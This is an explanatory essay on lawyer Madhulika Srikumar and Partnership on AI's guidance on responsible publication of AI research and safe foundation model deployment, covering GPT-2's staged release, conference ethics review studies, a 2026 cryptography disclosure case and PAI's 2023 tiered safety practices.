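# Madhulika Srikumar on responsible publication of AI research and safe deployment of foundation models

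## Srikumar's career and the question of what AI developers should release

Madhulika Srikumar is a lawyer who leads the AI Safety Program at Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit in which AI companies, universities and civil society groups draw up voluntary guidance on AI. Much of Srikumar's work there concerns release: what researchers and companies should make public when they have built a new AI system, what they should hold back, and what they should check beforehand. PAI addressed researchers on this subject in 2021, with recommendations on responsible publication, and companies in 2023, with guidance on deploying foundation models. (A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. The models behind today's chatbots are examples.)

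People disagree about release partly because openness has served AI research well. When scientists publish, others can check their results, and students without a large company's budget can build on them. But propagandists can also use a program that writes fluent news copy, and nobody can take back a model once others have copied it.

### From Indian data law to AI policy

Srikumar earned a master's degree in law (LL.M.) at Harvard Law School as an Inlaks Foundation scholar. Before joining PAI, Srikumar held posts at two think tanks, the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) in New Delhi and New America in Washington, according to *Madhulika Srikumar*, a profile from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Srikumar sits on CSER's advisory board and works with its researchers on proposals to regulate computing power for safety, asking whether such rules would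 be fair to poorer countries that also want access to it.

Srikumar was a program lead in PAI's Safety-Critical AI initiative in September 2021, when AIhub's *The Machine Ethics podcast* (2021) carried an interview about responsible research. Srikumar was leading the AI Safety Program by July 2026, when *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) discussed supervising AI systems that act on a user's behalf.

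Srikumar's writing from the ORF years deals mostly with the narrower question of how Indian police obtain evidence held by American technology companies. *Hitting Refresh* (Mohanty and Srikumar, 2017) starts with the mutual legal assistance treaty, through which one government asks another for evidence in a criminal case. Most analysts already thought the system was broken, and Mohanty and Srikumar interviewed Indian investigators, policymakers and service providers to find out what was slowing it down from India's perspective.

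A year later Srikumar wrote about Indian law in an opinion piece for The Wire, an Indian news site. An undercover reporter had filmed a senior executive of Paytm, India's most popular mobile wallet, claiming that the company handed over user data after a call from the Prime Minister's Office. Paytm replied that it answered only legally compliant requests. Srikumar argued that the law was the larger problem because it required so little. Police relied on a section of the 1973 Code of Criminal Procedure that its drafters never meant for electronic data, and they could request data without a court's approval. Srikumar wanted judges to authorise access and companies to publish how many requests they received and how many they answered.

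The fullest version of the argument is in the Observer Research Foundation's *India-US data sharing for law enforcement* (2019), which Srikumar wrote with Sreenidhi Srinivasan, DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo and Peter Swire. US law barred American providers from disclosing the content of communications unless a request met the US standard of probable cause, even where the crime took place abroad and neither victim nor suspect was a US person. By some Indian estimates, requests through the treaty route took an average of three years and four months. Indian policymakers had been calling for data localisation, a legal duty to store data inside the country. Srikumar and her co-authors argued that localisation would not lead companies to disclose more, because US law binds American companies wherever their servers are. They preferred an agreement under the US CLOUD Act, which lets police in an approved country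 send requests directly to American companies. To help India qualify, they proposed that courts authorise individual requests and that India set up "qualified entities" to handle the sensitive data.

Srikumar also worked on AI in this period, convening ORF's annual "AI For All" dialogue in Mumbai and leading its work on algorithmic bias, according to New America's *Madhulika Srikumar*. Saran and Srikumar (2018) argued in *AI has a gender problem. Here's what to do about it* that three fast-growing applications (sex robots, autonomous weapons and female-voiced assistants) reproduced patriarchal stereotypes. But the data-sharing work is arguably the better guide to what came later. It proposes that someone other than the interested party decide, by known criteria, before the information is shared. PAI's advice on AI releases also relies on checks made in advance, but it differs greatly in that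 no statute or court enforces them.

### Comparing thirty-six sets of AI principles

By 2018, companies, governments and coalitions were issuing many statements of AI ethics. Jessica Fjeld recalled that she seemed to hear of a new set "every other day" and wanted some kind of yardstick (Berkman Klein Center, *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, 2020). *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) provided one. Srikumar was the last of its five authors.

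The team laid 36 prominent documents side by side and found what Fjeld and Nagy (2020), in their summary, called "a growing consensus" around eight themes. Cyberlaw Clinic (2019), the Harvard law clinic involved in the project, had listed them at an earlier stage:

- safety and security
- transparency and explainability
- privacy
- fairness, including the avoidance of discrimination
- accountability
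- human control over technology
- the promotion of human values
- professional responsibility

Many of the documents covered all eight themes, and just under half referred to human rights. The researchers distinguished 47 individual principles within the themes and found notable differences in how the documents interpreted the same principle.

This kind of consensus is limited, because two companies can both endorse transparency while one publishes its model and the other publishes only a press release. The themes can also conflict. Transparency is a reason to publish a powerful model and security may be a reason to withhold it, so general agreement on both does not help a developer choose between them. And because the researchers compared texts, their study does not show whether the organisations behind those texts followed them.

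The guidelines of the period offered very little on release. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, found only a few that acknowledged that limited release might sometimes be appropriate. Crootof named three: a report on malicious uses of AI, OpenAI's charter, and an assessment list from a European Union expert group.

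### What Partnership on AI is

PAI is one of the bodies that set out to put principles into practice. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM announced it on 28 September 2016, according to the encyclopedia article *Partnership on AI*, and an Apple executive joined the board in January 2017. Those companies initially supported it with multi-year grants. Companies and philanthropies now fund it. The MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* records a $750,000 grant in 2025, and Partnership on AI (2026) announced another $500,000 in May 2026 from Humanity AI, a pooled philanthropic fund.

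The Partnership on AI (PAI) advises the companies that fund it, which is an obvious problem for its independence. Its *Transparency and Governance* describes how it tries to address this. Companies give their main contributions as general support rather than for specific projects. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from non-profits, and the directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide what a given project concludes. These rules make it hard for a company to buy a particular recommendation, but they do less to address a subtler pressure on staff, who need partners to adopt their guidance and so have reason to write guidance that partners will accept. Outsiders can't easily judge how strong that pressure is, because VentureBeat reported in 2020 that PAI rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a given policy paper.

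PAI also cannot compel anyone to follow its advice. It issues no licences or fines, and a partner that ignores it breaks no law. Its influence depends on companies wanting to be seen to follow good practice, on regulators or customers using its standards, and on which organisations join. Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* lists OpenAI, Meta, Google, DeepMind and Microsoft among its partners, but not Anthropic, another leading developer.

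Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from PAI in October 2020 after about a year, writing that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" and that civil society's role in the partnership was shrinking. Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, told VentureBeat that PAI worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour. Access Now's letter is one group's testimony about one year, and the group also disagreed with PAI on substance. It wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition, which a body that includes the sellers of those technologies was unlikely to endorse. But its complaint about corporate behaviour doesn't depend on that disagreement, and any assessment of PAI's guidance must include what companies did differently because of that guidance.

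### GPT-2 and the argument over withholding a model

The question of what AI developers should release became a public dispute in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt for several coherent paragraphs. Given two sentences about unicorns living in the Andes, it produced a nine-paragraph news article. Machine learning researchers normally shared such advances, a norm the field's early leaders had built deliberately, but OpenAI released only part of its work. Crootof recounts that the company published a small version of the model, with 117 million parameters (the numbers set during training), and some code for generating text from it. It held back key elements of the dataset, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run and modify it.

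OpenAI said it feared that people would use the full model to generate misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam. In May it released a version with 345 million parameters and said it would share versions with 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters with selected partners working on countermeasures. By late October it was about to release the full model. In a staged release like this one, a developer widens access in steps and checks for harm between them.

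Some observers welcomed the caution. Others accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of its own product to get attention. Still others said that a company founded on openness had betrayed its mission and should call itself "ClosedAI".

The charge of exaggeration raises a problem that remains after GPT-2. Crootof calls it the pretext problem, in which a developer cites safety to justify secrecy that really serves its business. Crootof replies that a developer can withhold a model and still be open about what it can do and why it stays private, so that others can weigh the stated reasons and ridicule the bad ones. OpenAI did much of this. But openness only partly solves the problem, because outsiders without the model have to judge the danger largely on evidence that the developer selected. Sharing the larger versions with partners eased this a little, and it also reduced another drawback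 of closed publication, its tendency to favour big institutions over small ones.

Other developers' subsequent actions are more informative than the commentary. Hugging Face limited its release of a chatbot and described how people might misuse it. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI declined to release the large version of GROVER, a similar text generator, partly because OpenAI's argument persuaded them. Connor Leahy, whom Crootof describes as a "curious hacker", independently reproduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model and planned to publish it, but then decided not to, to help establish responsible norms.

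Leahy's case suggests that one company's example can restrain people who owe it nothing. It also means that OpenAI's secrecy had failed as a barrier within months, since one determined outsider could get past it, and the larger model stayed unpublished for a while only because Leahy chose not to release it. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released a 345-million-parameter generator on the grounds that models of equivalent size were already public. If every developer reasons that way, the least cautious one sets the standard for the rest.

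### Why papers, interfaces and weights need different rules

Crootof cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that a project can be open about any of its science, source code, data, safety techniques or plans without being open about the rest. Much of the argument over GPT-2 treated openness as a single scale. For release decisions, the most useful distinction is between publishing a paper, offering an interface to the model and releasing its weights.

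A paper conveys knowledge, but readers who want the system it describes must still find data, pay for computing power and do the engineering. Publication therefore makes misuse easier but still leaves work to do. How much easier depends on the detail in the paper and the reader's means, and Leahy's replication shows that the remaining work can be modest. Before publication, authors can leave out a dangerous detail or delay the paper while others prepare defences. Afterwards they can do almost nothing, because readers already know the method.

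In a restricted release, the provider keeps the model's weights on its own servers, and users send requests and get answers through an interface. The risk is immediate, since a user needs no expertise to ask for a thousand fake reviews. But the provider can watch for abuse, refuse requests, close accounts, and repair or withdraw the model. Srikumar and Nguyen note that one set of Anthropic's filters increased the computing a model needed by 23%, until the company cut the increase to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving the more intensive analysis for the small share that looked risky. Filters also miss some abuse, and the arrangement leaves the provider in charge of who may use the model and who may study it.

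In an open release, the developer publishes at least the weights, so that others can download, run and change the model. Researchers can then inspect it, and a small firm or a public university can adapt it without asking permission or sending its data to a company abroad. But anyone can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and run it where the developer can't monitor its use. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old copies. Filtering and account bans, the main tools of a restricted release, work only if someone else who hosts the model applies them.

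The safeguards therefore have to come at different times. A company that offers its model through an interface can reasonably learn some things from early users and correct course, but a developer about to publish weights has to do most of its testing first. Staging is useful here because the developer can start with a small model or a restricted release and stop before the step it can't reverse. Staging is only worth the delay if someone looks for harm between the steps and rivals don't release an equivalent model in the meantime.

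Crootof observes that developers can always release withheld research later but can never recall published research, and that nobody can predict every misuse. Those two facts alone would favour withholding almost everything, so Crootof warns that a strong precautionary rule would paralyse useful work. Crootof proposes that developers weigh several factors before they publish, including who might suffer, how likely and how lasting the harm would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what the public would lose if the work stayed private. It is harder to decide who should weigh these factors. The researchers know the system best but have the most to gain from publishing, while an outside board or government agency would have less of a stake and probably less knowledge. Crootof suspects that the right decision-maker might depend on the type of harm.

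## How AI research should be reviewed before publication

Crootof left open who should weigh the dangers of a piece of research. On 6 May 2021 the Partnership on AI (PAI) proposed sharing the job among three groups: researchers, who know a project best; their leaders, who can still change it; and the conferences and journals that decide whether to publish it. Its white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), makes two recommendations to each group. Rosie Campbell led the project and the writing, and Srikumar is credited with giving feedback. Srikumar discussed the white paper that August on a podcast, *Responsible AI Research with Madhulika Srikumar* (Byford and Srikumar 2021), which also covered OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, scientific openness, and ethical reflection in proportion to what a project contributes.

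The white paper is about downstream consequences, the effects on society when research is applied. In the US, institutional review boards at universities protect the people who take part in federally funded studies. They generally don't consider harm to anyone else, and much of the AI research that companies fund is outside their authority. A facial recognition team could get consent from every person in its dataset and still build a tool for mass surveillance, and a review board would have no reason to object.

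### Six recommendations to three groups

PAI asks researchers to explain in their papers how large an advance they are making and why they pursued it, discuss its possible consequences, and state how much computing power they used, even where no conference requires it. Reporting computing power helps others reproduce the work and estimate its environmental impact. It also indicates how much a malicious group would have to spend to train a similar model. PAI also asks researchers to make conversations about harm routine, for example by holding seminars on their own projects and asking colleagues in other disciplines what they foresee.

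PAI recommends that research leaders ask about possible harms while a project is still an idea, when the team can still choose different data or change its aim. Once the paper is finished, the team can change little but the wording. PAI argues that if leaders did this well, conferences would rarely need to withhold anything. It also wants leaders to commend researchers who point out harms, because these researchers otherwise risk losing funding, having a paper rejected, or seeing a rival publish first during a long review.

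Conferences and journals have the most leverage, since jobs, grants and tenure depend on publication. PAI asks them to have peer reviewers also judge how well authors have engaged with the downstream consequences of their work. The computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2018. PAI also recommends a separate process, run by experts from several disciplines, for papers that may be too dangerous to publish as they stand.

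One of the scheme's two main design choices is proportionality, which means that the more a paper contributes, the more original reflection it should include. Papers that improve facial recognition all raise the same concern about surveillance, and if each discussed it from scratch, readers would get many versions of the same generic paragraph. Partnership on AI therefore advises authors to cite a good existing discussion of the shared risk and concentrate on what their own work newly makes possible.

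The other choice is to separate two judgements that reviewers could easily confuse. Peer reviewers judge whether the authors have thought seriously about harm, much as they judge whether the authors know the earlier literature. The separate panel decides whether the harm is bad enough to stop publication. Authors would have good reason to misrepresent the dangers if describing them honestly could get their paper rejected.

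### How a face-swapping paper would fare

PAI mentions video manipulation as a case of clearly risky research. To see how the two steps would work, suppose a team submits a paper on a method for putting one person's face on another's body in video. The method needs a single photograph, where older ones needed hundreds.

The authors should name a legitimate use, such as digital effects in films. They should also acknowledge that people could use the method to make sexual deepfakes of someone without consent, and point to algorithms that detect manipulated video. They can cite others on deepfakes in general, but they have to think through for themselves the effect of needing only one photograph, which makes anyone with a picture online a potential target. A peer reviewer would mark the paper down if it discussed only films, and would count a frank discussion of the risks in its favour, however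 alarming it was.

If a reviewer then flagged the paper as a significant risk and it otherwise deserved acceptance, the panel would look for a way to publish it in some form. The panel might ask the authors to redact part of the method, release it in stages, or give the code only to vetted people. It would also investigate the risks itself, because PAI warns against treating the authors' list of risks as complete.

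The two steps work less well together if another team later makes the same method a third cheaper to run. A short statement with a citation would do for such a small contribution, but even a small saving might make mass abuse worthwhile. PAI recognises in a footnote that a minor improvement can push a harmful technology past a tipping point, and it leaves such cases to the panel. However, the panel sees only what someone flags, and two sentences about a modest saving give a reviewer little reason to flag a paper. The two steps are also not fully separate, since a candid statement may itself lead a reviewer to flag the paper.

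### PAI's objections to its own advice

The white paper discusses over several pages how its recommendations could backfire. Authors might hide the serious risks, and companies might write at length about minor harms to draw attention away from their core business. PAI's answer is the rule just described, that nobody should decide on publication from the authors' account alone. PAI also warns that authors might understate a paper's contribution so that less reflection is expected of them, but it offers no remedy. This seems less worrying, because authors who want a paper accepted have a much stronger reason to exaggerate its contribution.

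Researchers might also come to resent the exercise as box-ticking. To prevent this, Partnership on AI can only list what organisers should avoid, such as slow reviews, unexplained decisions and a lack of worked examples. The form could also give authors and reviewers false security if they complete it and assume they have found every risk.

A detailed discussion of misuse might show criminals how to carry it out. PAI suggests that authors submit the full discussion for review and redact the sensitive parts before publication. This is sensible for work that reviewers see first, but many AI researchers post their papers online before review.

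PAI says that most research can responsibly be published as widely as possible, and that redaction and staged release are for rare cases, but it could not say which cases those are. Biologists sort laboratory work into biosafety levels, and PAI lists developing an equivalent for AI among the problems it left unsolved. It suggests some factors that might raise the level, including whether the research makes an activity vastly more scalable or enables the impersonation of humans.

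Biology also supplied a possible model for the panel. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on whether and how to publish research that could help someone cause an epidemic. PAI encouraged AI researchers to consider a similar body and hoped they would not wait for a comparable disaster. But the board covers only the US, and its influence is uncertain. It once recommended redacting parts of some research, then withdrew the recommendation after the scientists submitted a revised manuscript, so it is unknown whether they would have complied.

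Some of the other unsolved problems are practical. Peer reviewers were already overstretched, and few could assess effects on society. PAI suggested a database of outside experts but noted that reviewers are usually unpaid and that some of these experts might lack the funding to take on the extra work. It also found no reliable way to tell a company that withholds code for safety from one that does so to protect a product, which is Crootof's pretext problem. It left rules for deploying products to later work.

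### The 2022 comment and voluntary review

Srikumar was the first of eleven authors on the follow-up, a comment in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Campbell, by then at OpenAI, was another. Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, observed that most conferences and journals still had no ethics review, and they placed the existing kinds on a sliding scale according to what authors had to do:

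- **Impact statement.** In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to discuss its broader impact, positive and negative.
- **Checklist.** In 2021 NeurIPS instead asked authors to work through a list of questions, one of which concerned negative effects on society. Reviewers could refer papers to an ethics committee.
- **Code of ethics.** Authors submitting to ICLR, another leading conference, had to read and acknowledge a code but did not have to write about ethics unless their paper called for it.

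The comment also records that *Nature Machine Intelligence* cited the white paper in an editorial announcing that authors whose research involves identifying people would have to supply an ethical statement. The white paper directly influenced the journal, but the two were already connected, since the journal's Liesbeth Venema had been one of the white paper's main outside contributors.

Srikumar and colleagues made three proposals. Conference organisers should study how researchers respond to ethics review and publish the results. More fields should try ethics review, especially those close to applications, since the top computer vision conferences had no such process while the more theoretical NeurIPS did. The community should also set up regular meetings where organisers can discuss their experiences with social scientists, lawyers and public interest groups. The model for these meetings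 was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists worked out norms for research on recombinant DNA.

Because nobody yet knew which methods worked, they suggested that a conference might find it easier to make review voluntary at first. Authors and reviewers could get used to the task, authors would have no reason to game it, and organisers could learn what helped. But a voluntary scheme will attract researchers who already worry about misuse and probably miss the author of a careless face-swapping paper. An organiser could therefore run a successful scheme for years and learn little about the people they most need to reach.

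Some of these meetings had already begun. *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), by CIFAR, Partnership on AI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, reports on a workshop for conference organisers that February. Participants thought checklists helped researchers get started but could stop them from looking for anything not listed. They recommended combining checklists with open-ended statements. They also suggested prizes for ethically careful papers and a chance to revise and resubmit in a field that rewards speed.

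### What authors wrote in 2020

NeurIPS required impact statements for one year, in 2020. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, extracted the statement from each of the 1,898 published papers. The average length was 169 words. The shortest statements were two words, "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, with a rate of 25% in theory and 2% in applications. This is roughly what the organisers intended, since they had said that very theoretical papers could opt out.

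Authors tended to emphasize positive effects. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude proxy, and the gap is not large. But it is consistent with the findings of Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read 300 statements closely and found that some authors left out negative effects or denied that there were any. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey of NeurIPS authors, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. However, 16% had sought outside help, and some supporters of the requirement valued the thinking that went into a statement more than the statement itself.

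These figures are weak evidence against PAI's scheme. Under the proportionality rule, an incremental paper should have a short statement, and word counts can't be used to tell a suitably brief statement from a lazy one. NeurIPS also set no quality standard for the statements in 2020, whereas PAI would have had reviewers judge them. The results do show what to expect when authors must write a statement but aren't rewarded for writing a good one. They are little help in judging whether the requirement changed anyone's research, since most authors had presumably finished the work before they started writing.

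### What authors changed after an ethics flag

Later ethics reviewers had more power. In 2021, reviewers flagged 300 papers for the NeurIPS ethics committee, and the conference accepted several conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds. The organisers wrote afterwards that authors had improved their papers in response, although ethics reviewers did not always agree on what counted as an ethical issue.

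*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder question of whether authors improve the research as well as the paper. ICLR makes all its submissions and reviews public, including those of rejected papers. The team collected 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 that a reviewer had flagged for ethics review, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They then searched for later versions of these projects, read each candidate pair by hand, and kept 446 pairs. For each pair, they compared how the two versions handled the part of the work that had worried the reviewer.

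In 217 cases, the authors had made no visible change related to the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed how they wrote about it, such as by adding a paragraph on limitations. Together these make up 83% of the cases. In the remaining 76, the authors had changed their methods (such as the data or the evaluation), their procedures (such as consent or access to the data), or both.

The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, and some of those concessions were missing from the next version. Only three of the 25 authors invited for an interview agreed, which is too few to generalize from. Their accounts fit the pattern, though, and one called peer review "really about an editorial process".

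The 83% figure has several limitations. Nishi and colleagues note that they could not count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. They also left out flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have changed the work to get in. The coders recorded whether authors acted on a concern, but not whether the concern was sound. In most of the 25 histories, only one of three to five reviewers had raised it. The study also has no comparison with technical criticism, which authors may ignore just as often. On the other hand, some of the 76 changes might have happened without any flag.

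Even so, this is much better evidence than the 2020 statements provide. It supports the worry in the 2022 comment that authors will game a review that affects their scores. It gives less support to voluntary review, because authors who drop a concession after review seem unlikely to have volunteered it. It also strengthens PAI's case for asking about harm at the start of a project. No conference can carry out that recommendation alone, but funders can. Stanford University already requires AI researchers who apply for certain grants to identify risks to society and explain how their research design will reduce them.

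Nishi and colleagues propose that conferences require an ethics submission before the full paper, and that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. Disclosure could leave authors worse off for being candid, as PAI feared, so Nishi and colleagues suggest showing the earlier flag only to an independent ethics reviewer, not to the people who score the paper.

### Anthropic's cryptography papers

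A case from November 2026 shows how review can work when no conference is involved. The comparison with PAI's recommendations is this report's own and does not come from PAI or Srikumar.

On 16 November Anthropic gave independent cryptographers and the US government drafts of several papers that its unreleased Claude models had produced. The main paper described a way for a future quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US encryption standards designed to resist such machines. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Anthropic published the papers on 30 November, after a weekend of rumours that an AI company had broken everyday encryption.

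The same day, a new panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which concluded that the attack does not threaten the standards at present. Both standards rely on lattices built from blocks of a fixed size, and designers add blocks to increase security. The new attack gains its advantage as the blocks themselves get larger. Against the smallest versions in use, it would need more than 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations, and older attacks that are already hopeless would be faster. But CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, and design systems so that they can quickly replace one scheme with another.

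Much of this resembles what PAI wanted. The contribution was large and received correspondingly close scrutiny, and relevant experts assessed its consequences separately from its mathematical merit. Publishing in full also looks right by PAI's standard, since the attack is useless today and defenders need time to prepare for a better one. CIRG also asked AI companies to report what they had tried and which systems resisted, going further than the disclosures PAI requested from authors.

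The differences are mostly about who had power over publication. Anthropic posted the papers itself, so there was no conference or journal to act on PAI's advice. The company chose whom to consult and when to publish, and CIRG offers advice on disclosure but has no authority to delay it. The arrangement worked because Anthropic was willing to cooperate. In July, the company had also coordinated with the designers of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, before publishing a weakness in it, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026).

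This is also unusually easy to do in cryptography. Experts can estimate the resources an attack would require, and there are identifiable people to warn who can repair or replace the system. A panel considering the face-swapping paper would have no such estimate and would need to warn everyone with a photograph online.

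## How the 2023 guidance matches safety practices to models

The 2021 white paper covered research and left rules for deploying products to later work. On 24 October 2023, a week before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, PAI released a first version of those rules, *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, for public comment. The guidance is for model providers, the organisations that train foundation models others may build on. On PAI's website, a provider enters its type of model and its planned release and gets a list of safety practices for that combination.

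### Who wrote the guidance

Partnership on AI (PAI) credits Srikumar with leading the work. According to its *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*, PAI formed a steering committee in December 2022 that included members from the American Civil Liberties Union, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta and the philanthropic firm Omidyar Network. Drafting started in April 2023 with a workshop that IBM co-hosted, and people from more than 40 institutions eventually took part.

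The working group had fifteen members. Eight worked for companies (Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), five for research and policy organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Future Society, and two, including Srikumar, for PAI. One of the five was Carolyn Ashurst, first author of the study of NeurIPS impact statements.

Company staff know which tests are practical and what they cost, so a group without them might have written rules that nobody could follow. But they made up just over half of the group, which was writing rules for their own employers. PAI lists the members but not who argued for what, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies weakened the guidance. PAI also cautions against reading the text as the view of any contributor or organisation. This means a company did not commit itself to the guidance by sending someone.

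### Choosing a model type and a release type

The provider first picks one of three model types:

- **Specialised.** The model does one narrow task and has little potential for harm elsewhere. PAI's example is a music generator.
- **Advanced.** This covers chatbots and other general-purpose models, and also narrow models that could do serious damage, such as voice imitators and some scientific models.
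- **Frontier.** The model is general-purpose and significantly more capable than the current state of the art.

The provider then picks one of four release types: open release, restricted release, closed development (only staff and a few outside testers can use the model), or research release (the provider demonstrates an idea that would need much more work before anyone could sell it). A provider that later makes a major update, such as adding video to a text model, should repeat the process.

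Size alone does not determine a model's type, and a provider in doubt should choose the more capable type. This matters even for PAI's own example, because one sign of an advanced model is that people struggle to tell its audio from the real thing, even if it produces nothing else. A program that writes background music for a video game is therefore specialised, but one that convincingly imitates a famous singer is probably not specialised.

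The frontier type is harder to apply. On PAI's website, a model may qualify if it meets any one of several conditions, one of which is that users can have it take actions in the real world. That condition has become less useful for identifying frontier models. Srikumar and Nguyen report that "action" tools, which edit files, run code or make payments, rose from 27% of the tools AI agents use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Read literally, the condition would classify any cheap system that can send an email as a frontier model. Under a looser checklist that PAI published in November 2024, a model "could be considered" frontier if it meets at least some of the conditions. This avoids the absurd result but leaves more to the provider's judgement.

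### A music generator and a frontier model compared

The guidance lists 22 possible guidelines. Five apply during research and development, six before deployment, and four after it. The other seven concern effects on society throughout these stages. Most guidelines include baseline practices, which are the suggested minimum, and recommended practices, which go further.

PAI's 2024 checklist, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, sets out 22 safety practices. Ten apply to an openly released music generator, and all 22 apply to a frontier model in restricted release.

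| | Music generator, open release | Frontier model, restricted release |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 10 | 22 |
| During development | Look for new risks; match security to the model's low general risk; set up risk management | The same tasks with stricter security, plus a written plan in advance and small-scale trials |
| Testing before release | Internal tests, with reviewers from several disciplines if the uses are sensitive | Internal tests with such reviewers in every case, plus outside evaluators and red teams (people who try to make the model misbehave) |
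| Safeguards | Where applicable, safety features that users can't easily remove | Terms of use, eligibility checks, limits on volume of use, content filters |
| After release | Reading users' comments on public forums (recommended only) | Constant monitoring, incident reports, rules for suspending or retiring the model |
| Effects on society | A living wage for data workers; channels for feedback | The same, plus checks on human rights, the environment and jobs, and tools for labelling synthetic media |

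The difference is partly due to the lower stakes. A bad song harms few people, and a small developer would probably ignore a demand for a human rights assessment. It is also partly due to the open release. The guidance gives the music developer no guideline on retiring the model because, as PAI notes, a developer cannot shut down systems that other people have built with the model's weights.

The number of guidelines is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous PAI thinks a release is. PAI says that its advice grows with both capability and availability, and it advises against starting with an open release for frontier models. Yet its longest list of guidelines is for a restricted release, because a provider that controls its model can take more measures.

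### Planning and testing in steps

Several of the frontier guidelines were unusual in 2023. Many companies already published a "system card" with a new model, describing its tests and known risks. PAI proposed a "pre-systems card", which the provider writes before research begins to describe the development team, the planned safety tests and the intended approach to training data. Medical researchers register trials in advance for a similar reason. If they name their tests beforehand, they can't omit the ones that go badly without others noticing.

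This works only if someone outside the company sees the plan. PAI describes the card as a disclosure, but its baseline practices require the provider to submit it to regulators only where the law demands it. PAI recommends, but does not require, sharing it with independent experts. Where no such law applies, a company could meet the baseline without showing the card to anyone outside.

The next practice is "responsible iteration". The provider forecasts what the model will be able to do, trains and tests a smaller version, fixes the problems it finds, and revises the forecast before continuing. It then tries the finished model in a limited setting before full deployment. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 resembled this last step. PAI calls the practice "emerging and less-explored". Its usefulness depends heavily on how well small versions predict what large ones will do, and early tests may give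 false reassurance if a dangerous ability appears only at full scale.

PAI also recommends a safety case, a written argument for why the model is safe enough to develop. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power have long written safety cases. PAI lists the safety case only as a recommended practice, so a provider can meet the baseline without writing one.

### Letting outsiders test the model

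The most demanding guideline may be the one on external evaluation. As a baseline, providers should give outside researchers enough access, computing power and time to test the model before deployment, and should consult independent auditors. They should then publish the methods and results, except where publication would be dangerous. That exception leaves room for Crootof's pretext problem, since a provider could call a finding dangerous when it is merely embarrassing. PAI adds that robust auditing "remains an open challenge".

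Companies often object that such access puts their intellectual property at risk. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee and chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit, rejects this in the institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*. Outside evaluators already examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect. Khlaaf's comparison shows that access is feasible, though regulators in those industries can require it.

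### The 2024 revision and PAI's advice to the EU

Public comments persuaded PAI that it had put too much responsibility on model providers. In 2024 it added advice for companies that adapt, host and build on open models. That November it published checklists for the three situations it thought most distinct: a frontier model in restricted release, a general-purpose model in open release, and a frontier model that a company builds into its own products without releasing it. PAI expected the last situation to become more common, as it already was for systems that recommend posts and videos.

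While the European Union was drafting a code of practice for general-purpose AI, Partnership on AI (PAI) advised the drafters in *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*. PAI recommends that rule-makers expect to revise their rules, vary them by model and release type, and cover companies other than model providers. It supports each recommendation with its own experience, and the second is essentially the grid from its 2023 guidance.

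The EU published the final code in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers many of the same practices as PAI's guidance for the most capable models, including outside evaluation and incident reports. PAI had said that it meant its checklists to inform the code, but that doesn't show that they did, and many other groups also advised the drafters. Signing the code is voluntary, but unlike a company that declines to follow PAI's guidance, a provider that refuses to sign must show in some other way that it meets its legal duties under the EU's AI Act.

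### Voluntary guidance and binding law

No such law backs PAI's guidance. At the launch, Partnership on AI (2023) described it as guidelines "for voluntary action", and PAI states that it does not intend the guidelines to replace regulation. Even a provider that follows them has a lot of freedom. The baseline practices say it should disclose severe risks to the labour market, but it decides which risks count as severe. It also writes its own criteria for retiring a model.

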